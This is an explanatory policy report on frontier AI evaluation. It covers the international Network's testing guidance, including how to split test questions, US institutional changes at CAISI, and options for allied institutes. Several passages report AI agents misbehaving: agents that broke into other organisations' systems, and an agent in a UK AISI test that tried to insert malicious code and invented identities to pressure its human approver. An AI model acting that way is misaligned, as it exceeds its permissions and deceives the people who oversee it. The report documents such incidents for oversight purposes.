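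Before the full run, the evaluator tries a few questions to catch errors early and compares the results with the developer's published scores. A large discrepancy may mean that the company hosting the model is running a compressed version or has set it up wrongly. For every run, the evaluator keeps the complete logs and notes the model version, host, prompts, temperature and scoring method, and whether safeguards were on. With such records, the institutes in the pilot could have found their error much faster.

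Afterwards the evaluator reads transcripts, especially of failures and odd results, and looks for refusals, cheating and signs that Larch recognised the test. Software can scan the rest, but the evaluator has to check the scanner and any automated judge against human verdicts on a representative sample. The final report gives the uncertainty along with the score.

### Splitting a test of 200 questions

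The most specific advice concerns elicitation. Evaluators should not improve their prompts on the questions they use for the final score. The members recommend splitting the questions into three sets: a handful for exploration (two to five, for example), typically 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final evaluation. The evaluator doesn't look at the last set until the tuning is complete. With 200 questions about network security, this could mean 4 for exploration, 146 for tuning and 50 for evaluation.

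To see what the split prevents, suppose the evaluator tries 20 prompts, and Larch would answer 60% of all possible questions correctly with any of them. A score of 60% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

Without a split, the evaluator runs all 20 prompts on all 200 questions. Some prompts score above 60% and some below by chance. If their scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will score about 66.5% on average, so the evaluator reports a result that is about 6.5 points too high.

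The usual confidence interval does not reveal the problem. A 95% interval lies entirely above a given prompt's true score about 2.5% of the time, but the evaluator has picked the highest-scoring of 20 prompts. If the prompts' scores were independent, the chance that the chosen prompt's interval contains the true score of 60% would be about 0.975^20, or 60%. In practice the prompts are tested on the same questions, so their scores rise and fall together, which makes the exaggeration smaller but does not remove it.

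With the split, the evaluator picks the best prompt on the 146 tuning questions and runs it on 50 questions not used to choose it. Any luck the prompt had on the tuning questions does not carry over, so its expected score is 60%. But a score from 50 questions is less precise than one from 200. The standard error doubles to 6.9 points, and the 95% interval is about 46% to 74% instead of 53% to 67%.

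An exaggerated score for a dangerous ability distorts comparisons between models, even though it errs on the side of caution. If another evaluator tried only three prompts on an equally capable model, the best prompt would score about 63% on average. Larch would look more dangerous only because its evaluator had tried more prompts.

For a test of this size, the recommended proportions leave too few questions to settle a close decision. According to a footnote in the document, they are a rule of thumb, and the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more than its share. An evaluator with 200 questions could reasonably hold back 100, which would narrow the interval to about 10 points either way. An evaluator with 10,000 questions wouldn't need to use 7,000 for tuning. Asking each of the 50 questions several times also helps by reducing the variation in Larch's answers,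 but it can't make up for the small number of questions.

Evaluators who want to compare their results need to hold back the same questions. If two of them each split the 200 questions at random, they will report scores on mostly different sets of 50, one of which may be harder. The document has evaluators record how they made the split, which lets others copy it. A standard would have to set one split for everyone and keep the held-back questions from developers.

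### What the document leaves out

The document excludes agents, human uplift studies and the interpretation of results. It also excludes red-teaming and other tests of safeguards, expert assessment, the newer "open-world" evaluations, the development of new tests, and propensities (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way).

| Part of risk management | What the document offers | What is missing |
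|---|---|---|
| Identification | A method for measuring what a model can do in existing tests | Severity, likelihood, and most of the tests that come closer to real use |
| Mitigation | Advice to record whether safeguards were on during a test | Any method for testing safeguards |
| Monitoring | Advice on logs, transcripts and automated scanners during a test | Monitoring in real use, alarms and incidents |

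This leaves out nearly everything that the decision to release Larch depended on. The practice networks test Larch as an agent, the 300 attempts to get harmful help test its safeguards, and the threshold of half the networks is a matter of interpretation. An evaluator could follow the document perfectly and report that Larch answers 60% of the written questions, give or take 14 points, without learning from it whether that is dangerous.

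The members had already tested safeguards in ten languages and agents in nine. But those exercises had produced more problems than settled methods, and it would have been premature to recommend a procedure in which the automated judge disagrees with people on a third of the tasks. The members also expect automated tests to be among the first that new evaluators run. The document is therefore a reasonable place to start, and it covers the parts of testing where early agreement does the least damage. It can't yet support a standard for managing the risks of frontier models, because the most worrying abilities involve agents and the most important mitigations are safeguards.

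### Three papers, and agents next

Three members each wrote a paper on questions that the February consensus had left open. The other members have not agreed to the advice in these papers. AISI summarises all three.

Singapore's paper is about testing whole systems. A customer uses Larch with tools, company data and filters, and the combination may fail where the model alone would not. Evaluators should therefore identify the particular system's risks, build a realistic environment and representative data, and measure both the result and how the system reached it. Singapore suggests using fixed rules, automated judges and people together to score both.

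Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, except for details that could help an attacker or leak into training data. An evaluator of Larch could publish the scoring rules and the number of attempts but withhold the questions and any successful jailbreaks. Outsiders could then understand the work more easily but not repeat it in full, so some of the reproducibility the members want would depend on trusted institutes sharing the withheld material with each other.

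To deal with limited time, money and access, the French institute advises evaluators to start from the decision their work will inform and ask which results would change it. They should then run cheap tests for any sign of a problem before starting a thorough investigation. If Larch's developer has already decided to treat the model as dangerous, for example, another week would be better spent on the safeguards than on refining the score. The advice also helps with the question of risk models, because evaluators will find it difficult to know which results would change a decision without some idea of how the harm would happen.

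There are some signs that others use the Network's work. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, links to the report on the languages exercise in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The link shows that the association knows the results, but it is weaker evidence than a developer changing its tests because of them. Among regulators, the EU AI Office has the most direct connection, since its staff ran some of the hacking tests and could apply that experience when they examine a developer's evaluations. On standards bodies, AISI says only, in general terms, that continued coordination with them will be necessary.

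The members plan to agree on further best practices, particularly for agents. Two of them have already continued the work of the third exercise. In June 2026, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) reported on a joint evaluation of agents that leak sensitive data during routine work, with no attacker involved. An agent may fail to identify a document as confidential, or to identify who is allowed to see it. Human and automated judges may also disagree about whether a leak occurred, because they interpret the task and its context differently. Guidance on agents will have to settle such cases before two institutes can expect to give the same agent the same score.

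## How United States priorities changed, and what happened to its institute

American drafts shaped much of what the Network agreed on in 2026, but by then the US government no longer described this work as safety work. The Trump administration has continued to test frontier models since January 2025, but for different reasons. White House officials and security agencies now make decisions that once seemed to be the institute's.

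### From safety to dominance

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Biden had used the order, a presidential instruction to federal agencies, to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results to the government. The revocation ended that requirement but did not close the US AI Safety Institute, which belonged to the Commerce Department and worked with developers by voluntary agreement.

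Trump signed a replacement order within days. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), the order is meant to keep the United States dominant in AI, for the good of its economy, its security and human flourishing. Trump also wanted American AI to be free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and he ordered his advisers to write an AI Action Plan.

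On 11 February 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul summits, that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry and objected to foreign governments considering tighter rules for American technology companies.

The Action Plan of July 2025 was more supportive of testing than the speech. The White House asked the renamed US centre to work with developers to evaluate their frontier models for national security risks, and to examine Chinese models. NIST was to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk framework. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes a passage from the plan on preparing for AI failures so that they do as little damage as possible to critical services. NIST and the centre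 were to work with industry to include AI in standards and response frameworks, and the October 2026 practices on control incidents continue this work.

The centre's February 2026 statement on the Network refers to both the Action Plan and the instructions of the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. In it, NIST promised that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network and for approaches that reflect "gold-standard measurement science". These promises are usually compatible, because American developers gain if other countries accept sound tests, but they could conflict if a sound test showed that an American model was more dangerous than its developer had claimed.

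By March 2026, the centre had five focus areas, which NIST (2026) presented to its advisers. They were the adoption of AI in the US economy, an international environment that supports the adoption of American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and the protection of American AI from adversaries. The first two are about selling and using AI, and the last two are about security but don't cover harm that an American model might cause without an adversary's involvement.

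| Aim | Since January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Safety as the declared purpose | Dropped |
| A duty on developers to report test results to the government | Dropped |
| Tests for cyber, biological and chemical threats | Kept |
| Voluntary agreements with developers | Kept, on renegotiated terms |
| Guidelines and voluntary standards | Kept, with US dominance of international standards as a goal |
| Work with other governments on evaluation | Kept, for new reasons |
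| Assessment of Chinese models | Added |
| Resistance to foreign regulation of American technology | Added |

The administration also differs from the Network's founders on how standards should emerge. The founders expected governments to compare their methods and agree on one. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* predicts that whoever builds the largest ecosystem "will set the global standards". On this view, a country's method becomes the standard because its companies have won the market. An American official could pursue both approaches, but would have less reason to compromise on a method if market share was going to determine the standard.

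### The security agencies take over in June 2026

Vance's emphasis on opportunity became harder to maintain once models could carry out serious cyberattacks. According to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article published by Hindustan Times, models such as Anthropic's Mythos threw the administration's hands-off strategy into disarray. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed a new executive order on the security of advanced AI.

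Suppose Larch's developer agrees to take part in the review this order set up. The NSA tests Larch's hacking ability with a classified benchmark, and its director decides whether the result makes Larch a "covered frontier model". If so, the government has 30 days to examine Larch before the developer gives it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public will not learn how Larch scored, though the developer presumably will.

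The developer can also refuse. The order rules out any mandatory licence or government clearance for developing or releasing a model, according to the National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. The Congressional Research Service sees this as a possible gap, and adds that the government may define covered models too narrowly or the review may be too short to find the risks. The order provided no new funding.

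The civilian centre has a small part in this. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of frontier model deployment. The Congressional Research Service lists NIST, the centre's parent, among the agencies those three consult. According to the Hindustan Times, the section on AI threats in a national security memorandum published the same week names security officials but not the centre.

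There is good reason to classify the benchmark, since an adversary who knew it could work out which attacks the US government can detect. Hickok (2026) acknowledges this in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but objects that outsiders can't tell how officials set the threshold or whether they apply it consistently. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies.

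Officials have since kept the voluntary framework for testing AI models secret, as well as the benchmark. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had finalised the framework in August but still had not released it. Developers can volunteer for the process even though its rules aren't public, but standards bodies can't build on a method they haven't seen.

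### The centre's new mandate

When Lutnick replaced the US AI Safety Institute with CAISI in June 2025, his department described the change as a break with the past. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the department as saying that "Censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The department added that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The criticism was odd because the institute had no power to regulate.

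The centre's tasks changed less than the language used to describe them. It still makes agreements, writes guidelines and runs evaluations, and NIST wants the evaluations to focus on "demonstrable risks". That phrase could exclude dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated, such as a future model that escapes human control, but it did not stop the centre from later helping to write the October 2026 practices on control incidents.

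Other tasks are new. The centre must look for hidden backdoors and malign foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems and track the state of international competition. It also represents the United States abroad, where it must guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and work with NIST staff towards American dominance of international standards. Vance's objection in Paris thus became part of a technical institute's mandate. An official with this mandate can help other countries improve their tests, but may have to argue against a law requiring American companies to run them.

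The mandate also limits the centre to leading *unclassified* evaluations. A classified NSA benchmark is therefore consistent with the mandate's wording, although the centre had already been doing similar work. According to the Wall Street Journal article, some officials thought the June order gave a new group a job the centre was already doing.

The centre's latest name includes "Super Intelligence" because of Trump's September order on terminology, so it is weak evidence about the centre's fortunes. The Pentagon's AI office changed its name for the same reason and said its existing programmes would continue, according to Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

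### Directors who did not stay

The centre had three heads between April and July 2026. The first was Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed him after four days, partly because of the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Accounts agree that he left within days but differ on whether officials fired him or asked him to resign.

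His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head, Bennet (2026) reported on 21 July in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Raman had to run the centre as well as NIST, which had many other duties, and in November the centre still had no permanent director.

The loss of directors did not necessarily mean a loss of technical expertise. Transformer describes the centre's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington and names Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, as the centre's head of AI safety. But ABC News mentions departures without saying how many or who left, so it is unclear how much of that expertise remained by the end of the year. Burns's firing may also deter candidates who have worked at a leading developer, the people most likely to understand the models.

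### Ten million dollars or fifteen

Congress appropriates $10 million a year for the centre, which is the figure in the Associated Press report on ABC News. Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. The centre is spreading the loan over two years.

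The two sources' comparisons with the United Kingdom are also consistent. UK AISI's £66 million is about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. That is almost six times the higher figure, as Transformer says, and nearly nine times the lower one, which the Associated Press rounds down to eight.

| Source of money | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| The centre's appropriation | $10 million |
| Half of the loan | $5 million |
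| Total in 2026 | $15 million |
| AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill in Congress | $20 million |
| UK AISI, for comparison | about $88 million |
| Great American AI Act, a draft bill | $100 million |

The loan raises the centre's budget by half for two years. After that, the budget will return to $10 million unless Congress makes up the difference, so the centre has to plan any longer-term hiring around that figure. A typical member of the Network had roughly the same budget in 2024, and most of those members were not responsible for testing the world's leading models before release.

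### What the centre stopped publishing

In June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The centre continued to test models and advise other agencies internally. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over evaluation. A White House spokeswoman denied any rift and said the whole administration was working closely together.

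The halt had at least one exception. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on 17 July, about a month later. GLM-5.2 is the Chinese open-weight model that Hugging Face used to investigate the attack on its systems. The centre judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released on 16 June. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, an American model from December 2025, so it was about six months behind. In hacking, it was about four months behind, matching a model from February. Both figures agree with the estimate UK AISI had cited for open models generally.

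The assessment shows what outsiders lose when such reports stop. It rates many models on one scale, where a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves half the tasks would solve about 91% of them after such a gain. The assessment includes error bars and a methods appendix. It also covers the model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 would help an agent develop software that exploits security flaws, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison. Developers seldom publish such results for a competitor's model on the same terms as for their own.

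The exception concerned a Chinese model, which may have been deliberate. According to NIST, the centre had also published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4, another Chinese open-weight model, in the spring. A report on a Chinese model serves the administration's aim of following the competition and does not embarrass any American company. However, two reports can't prove a deliberate policy, and the centre's reasons for publishing this one are not public.

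The halt on reports continued after the new framework was ready in August, which suggests that officials were not only waiting for the framework. Congress asked that month why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press found that the centre was still publishing no research. The centre did continue to publish guidance on how to run or supervise tests, including the incident practices in October. It can therefore still contribute methods to a standard, but without published assessments, readers can no longer check how those methods work on current American models.

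Even before the halt, the centre told the public little about those models. The Congressional Research Service notes that the early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

### Forty evaluations and three new agreements

Much of the centre's work grew during the same period. On 5 May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It already worked with Anthropic and OpenAI, so its partners now included most of the leading American developers. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that government evaluators can examine models before release, continue testing afterwards and work in classified settings. Developers often give the evaluators versions with weaker safeguards or none.

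By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. That is a meaningful amount of work for a small institute, though the total includes work from before Trump took office and does not show how thorough each evaluation was. It is not directly comparable with UK AISI's count of more than 30 models, since one model can go through several evaluations.

According to Transformer, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that the US centre found. The centre may have searched less thoroughly or had less time. It may also have reported its findings through classified channels, or the companies may have chosen not to mention them. The difference is a warning sign about the centre's effectiveness, but these possible explanations make it a weaker one.

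Soon after the centre announced the three agreements, White House officials had it take the announcement down while they finished the June order. The accounts include no report that the companies or the government cancelled the agreements.

The taskforce that the US AI Safety Institute set up in November 2024 to test models for national security risks continued after the change of president. It started with six departments and agencies and had participants from more than ten by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The centre has also worked with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI while keeping data confidential, and has started an initiative on standards for AI agents.

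The centre hosted the Network's San Diego meeting in December 2025 and invited industry and technical organisations. It brought its own draft on automated tests, which became one of the main sources for the members' guidance. The administration could easily have skipped the meeting, so the centre's role suggests that it did not want to leave the Network. In 2026, NIST also reported a joint exercise with UK AISI.

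### Who listens to the centre

The centre's tests apparently had little influence when the administration used export controls in mid-2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to Mythos and Fable. The centre seems to have tested one of the models days earlier, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. The Commerce Department, to which the centre belongs, formally took the decision, but Transformer describes the outcome as the result of a struggle between people with influence over the president, including the treasury secretary Scott Bessent, the chief of staff Susie Wiles and the former AI adviser David Sacks.

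The centre also had only a marginal role in the decision to delay and then approve GPT-5.6. No law requires officials or companies to act on its findings, so its influence depends on whether they choose to consider them.

By autumn, the centre was moving closer to the people who make such decisions. Reuters reported on 12 October that officials from the testing agency were to move to the White House. On 8 November, the Associated Press reported, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously, that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The Reuters report makes the officials' account more credible, but reporting "informally" could mean a weekly telephone call or an approval that the centre needs before it finishes an assessment.

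Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry or the president. Nobody has produced an example of a changed result. But White House officials had already decided when the centre could publish and who could lead it, so they could control what the public learns without changing any results.

Closeness to Trump could instead help the centre by giving it more prominence and perhaps more money. The dispute over Mythos partly supports this argument, because the centre had technical knowledge but lacked access to the people making the decisions. Such access need not require secrecy or political control. In Britain, Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of UK AISI, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute still publishes research. By November, the American centre had not seen these benefits. Its appropriation was unchanged,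 it had no permanent director, and it had not resumed its reports.

### A voluntary accord and a new task force

On 29 September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, Trump announced a voluntary safety accord with leading AI companies. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies promised to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intend, and to try to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

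These promises are the right tests for some dangers. An auditor who applied them to the July attack would find that OpenAI's agents had failed both. They are less useful for Larch, whose designers intend it to break into networks for security firms. Larch could pass an audit of whether it works as intended and still help a criminal group attack a hospital. Auditors would need a separate threshold for misuse, and each company still sets its own.

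Trump described the arrangement as "tremendous self-policing". In November the administration still had not said how it would monitor whether the companies kept their word. The US centre would be an obvious candidate to define what the auditors check, because its mandate covers guidelines and voluntary standards.

On 4 October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI and its contacts with companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with a senior Pentagon official and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. The Force reports to Trump and Wiles. None of its four named leaders comes from the Commerce Department, so the centre has no direct superior among them to argue for it.

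The Force's stated purpose is American leadership in AI, and Trump has repeatedly called warnings about the technology a "hoax". But the White House told the Associated Press that he has also commissioned a report on AI's risks from his council of science advisers. The Force could therefore bring test results to the president, or it could become another body that makes decisions without them. It was barely a month old when the Associated Press published its article.

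### The bills in Congress

The centre exists because a commerce secretary wanted it, and a later one could abolish it. Several members of Congress want to establish it in law.

The AI Security and Innovation Act is the proposal further along in Congress. The House science committee debated and amended it in the last week of June 2026. It would write the centre's existing work into law, which would make the centre harder for a hostile administration to abolish and might help it attract staff. Some members wanted to give the centre far more money, but a House rule prevented them from exceeding $20 million. The bill would only authorise that amount, and a separate appropriations law would have to provide the money.

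The Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, goes further. It would authorise $100 million, move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private organisations to audit frontier models. Developers would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The centre could refuse a licence to an auditor whose tests were poor, which would give it considerable influence over methods. Obernolte and Trahan had not formally introduced the bill by July. It had stalled because it would have overridden more state laws than most Democrats could accept, so the two tried to pass parts of it separately.

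The centre's place in government is also in dispute. The first bill orders a study of whether it should leave NIST, and some members have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State. The argument for moving it is that the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with criticising a successful product. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and experience in national security. Moving the centre to the Department of War, though, would put it in the same department as the NSA, and it would probably publish even less.

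The November elections changed the outlook for both bills. Democrats take over the majority in January 2027, and the industry coalition Chamber of Progress has asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Bills that the outgoing Congress does not pass by then lapse and have to be reintroduced. The centre's funding had not changed by 8 November. A Democratic majority will probably be less willing to override state laws and more open to funding a testing body, but Trump can veto what it passes.

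The centre also has an unusual ally in OpenAI, which called in June for it to have more resources and responsibilities. The company has an interest in this, since it may find a civilian institute it has worked with for years easier to deal with than an intelligence agency. Its support at least shows that the centre's tests have not driven developers away.

### Withdrawal, redirection or neglect

The record suggests that the United States stayed involved rather than withdrew. It remained in the Network, hosted a meeting and supplied a draft that other members used. At home, the government signed testing agreements with more developers, kept the taskforce and intervened in the release of American models more forcefully than Biden's government had.

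The United States has redirected its policy on AI testing. Since January 2025, the stated purpose of testing has moved from safety to security, competition with China and the spread of American technology. Since June 2026, the NSA has led the most sensitive tests in place of a civilian institute. These decisions were deliberate, and some are defensible. Cyberattacks are among the best-demonstrated dangers of frontier models, and the NSA knows more about cyberattacks than NIST does.

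The institute has been neglected, with a small appropriation, for which Congress shares the blame, and a long vacancy at the top. The White House also interfered by dismissing Burns and halting publication. Transformer judged in July that the centre was not under threat but had been sidelined, and the events of the following months support that judgement. The government still wants to know what frontier models can do, but it has become much less willing to let a civilian institute share that information.

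## What the network needs from the United States, and who else could supply it

The Network has relied on the United States for early access to unreleased models, measurement expertise, published results, the power to bring governments and companies together, and a route into formal standards. Other members could replace some of these fairly easily. How much they would have to replace depends on whether the United States leaves, becomes inactive, or stays for its own reasons.

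### Exit, silence and national aims

The United States could leave the Network by announcing it, because there is no treaty to withdraw from. The other nine members would lose American drafts and technical staff, and American developers would know that their government no longer backed the work. But the nine could then agree on methods that the United States opposed.

A silent member keeps its name on the documents and attends meetings but contributes little. There are already some signs of this. The reports on two of the three joint exercises don't list the United States as a participant, and the members' 2026 papers on open questions don't list it as an author. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* names the EU AI Office's safety unit, France and Singapore as the other contributors. Yet the July 2026 guidance draws heavily on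 a NIST draft, so American officials shaped it even if they wrote none of it.

A member can also stay active and use the Network for national aims, as NIST does in openly promising to advocate for American interests there. This is ordinary diplomacy unless it affects the Network's methods. If American officials opposed a test because American models did badly on it, the other members might end up with a worse method than they would have agreed on without the United States. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but when members work by consensus, the only public sign of a private objection would be an omission from the agreed text.

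### Access to unreleased models

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models before and after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reported that the agreements were not legally binding and that the institute planned to work with its British counterpart on feedback to the companies. UK AISI had already tested one Anthropic model before release. Most other members of the Network had no such access, and the Network never promised them any.

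The US government, then, mainly supplies permission for American companies to show unreleased models to a foreign government. It withdrew that permission in September 2026. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models until American agencies had tested them. A senior official said the White House wanted to secure American systems first. Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which the company said was available only to some American organisations. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so it had not lost all access.

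The White House reversed the policy after 17 days, according to the opinion piece *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied for the reversal. When Bloomberg asked him how long it would last, he said that anyone reliant on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (interview carried in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

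Even with permission, UK AISI may have too little time to test Larch. Suppose the developer plans to release Larch 45 days after it is ready for testing, and American agencies first take the 30 days that the June order allows them. UK AISI then has 15 days, or about 11 working days, but the AEF-1 standard says that at least 20 working days are often necessary. The developer could postpone the release but is not obliged to.

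If UK AISI permanently lost early access to American models, the US centre would be the only institute in the Network with regular early access, and it has stopped publishing its results. UK AISI could still test models after their release, which would help hospitals and other defenders prepare but would be too late to influence the release.

The EU AI Office depends less on goodwill, because it can investigate developers under the AI Act. It has had enforcement powers only since August 2026, and there is little public evidence yet of how it uses them. In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Her opinion of the law does not show that the Office has used it successfully. The Act also mainly covers models that companies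 sell in Europe, so it would probably do little about a model offered only to American organisations, such as Mythos 5.1. If Washington used export controls again, Brussels could order a developer to provide a model that Washington had ordered it to withhold.

Work on test methods would suffer less than work on the risks of particular models, because the institutes can use open-weight models without anyone's permission, as they did in the pilot and the hacking exercise. They can use these models to learn how to set up and score a test, and they need access to a closed model only to find out how dangerous that model is.

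### Measurement expertise

The most visible American contribution is NIST AI 800-2, the draft guideline on automated tests. *Best Practice* (2026), the July guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, refers readers to the draft for more detail on defining objectives, choosing tests and evaluating agents. If NIST dropped the draft or rewrote it for other purposes, the network's members would have to write that detail themselves.

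Other institutes in the network have the skills to supply what it needs from the United States. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), credits the United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan with leading the exercise on agents. The next guidance will also cover agents.

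Much American expertise is also outside the government. The Network recommends a protocol by METR alongside NIST's draft for tests of agents. For human uplift studies, it recommends advice from RAND, an American research organisation. The METR protocol and the RAND advice would still be available if the United States left the Network.

The security agencies' expertise would be harder to replace. People who investigate real attacks can judge whether twenty practice networks resemble a hospital's. But the NSA's benchmark is classified, so the Network as a whole probably has little of this expertise to lose.

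### Published results

The US centre has released almost no model assessments since June 2026, so the Network already has fewer opportunities to check one government's result on an American model against another's. In the pilot, the institutes found Singapore's error because three of them had tested the same model and shared their logs. If only UK AISI publishes a score for Larch, a similar error might go unnoticed.

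UK AISI is the obvious substitute for the United States. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. But it doesn't always name the models in its reports, and it needs the developer's consent to test each new model.

UK AISI has been frank about its own mistakes. Wählisch describes a July 2026 test in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project on GitHub and invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. UK AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored it, and the institute disclosed all this itself. This shows that a government institute can publish findings that embarrass it, but it is weaker evidence that the institute would publish findings that embarrass a company it depends on.

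### Convening power

The network does not need the United States as a host, because the United Kingdom now coordinates the work and the members met in Seoul in July 2026, with companies and civil society organisations present.

France has managed the seemingly harder task of getting American developers to attend and make promises. On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and seven companies together behind a declaration on AI safety and security, known as the Paris Call. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies, and *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) adds the Canadian developer Cohere. The developers promised to disclose known risks and to plan ways to interrupt their models. Evaluations should cover malicious use and loss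 of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory.

Such a directory could replace some of the results that the US centre no longer publishes, if its entries include test settings and scoring rules. But the French announcement contained no timetable or penalties, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. Signing therefore required little of the companies, and the call is not evidence that they would defy their own government. When the White House asked developers to withhold models from Britain, Anthropic appears to have complied.

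Britain wants to use its G20 presidency in 2027 for the same purpose. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered the country as an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles and standards, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Because both the United States and China belong to the G20, it is a better forum than the Network for reaching a political agreement, though it is less suited to deciding how to score a test.

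### A route into formal standards

The Network depends on the United States least for formal standards. If the United States left the Network, the same countries would still vote in the joint AI committee of ISO and the IEC. Singapore started that committee's project on benchmarks and red-teaming.

The network's members might lose some early drafts to build on. NIST's AI consortium, which includes more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations, now has a task group for "zero drafts" on testing. These are preliminary drafts that NIST feeds into the formal standards process. NIST says the consortium's aims include promoting American technology, so other countries might want to check the drafts for requirements that suit American companies. It is also unclear how much the group produces. FedScoop reported in May 2026 that NIST had published no record of the group's meetings or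 accomplishments.

The European Union has the only route discussed here that ends in a legal presumption of conformity, but the Commission has not requested a standard for frontier models. If it requested one, European committees could adapt the Network's guidance without American approval. American developers would have a reason to follow the resulting standard, because it would make selling in Europe easier.

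### What middle powers have agreed

In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then the British technology secretary, argued that Britain should work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. Reuters reported that many countries had become interested in UK AISI after it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Kendall added that this work should not weaken the relationship with the United States, home to five companies that control about 70% of the world's AI computing power. The plan's weakness is that middle powers can pool their testers but may still need American companies' cooperation, as Britain did to test Mythos, an American model.

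| Arrangement | What it offers | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| UK–Canada partnership, October 2026 | Work on interoperable security standards, exchange of information, possible coordinated evaluations | Which standards, by when, and whether either country will accept the other's test results |
| UK–Australia memorandum, May 2026 | Joint research, shared testing practice, staff exchanges | Whether Australia will get access to unreleased models |
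| German institute, decided in June 2026 | Analysis of advanced models, work on common standards | Its location, mandate and powers |
| "Technology stability board", proposed by Canada | Evaluation of models before release | Who would join, and whether it will exist |

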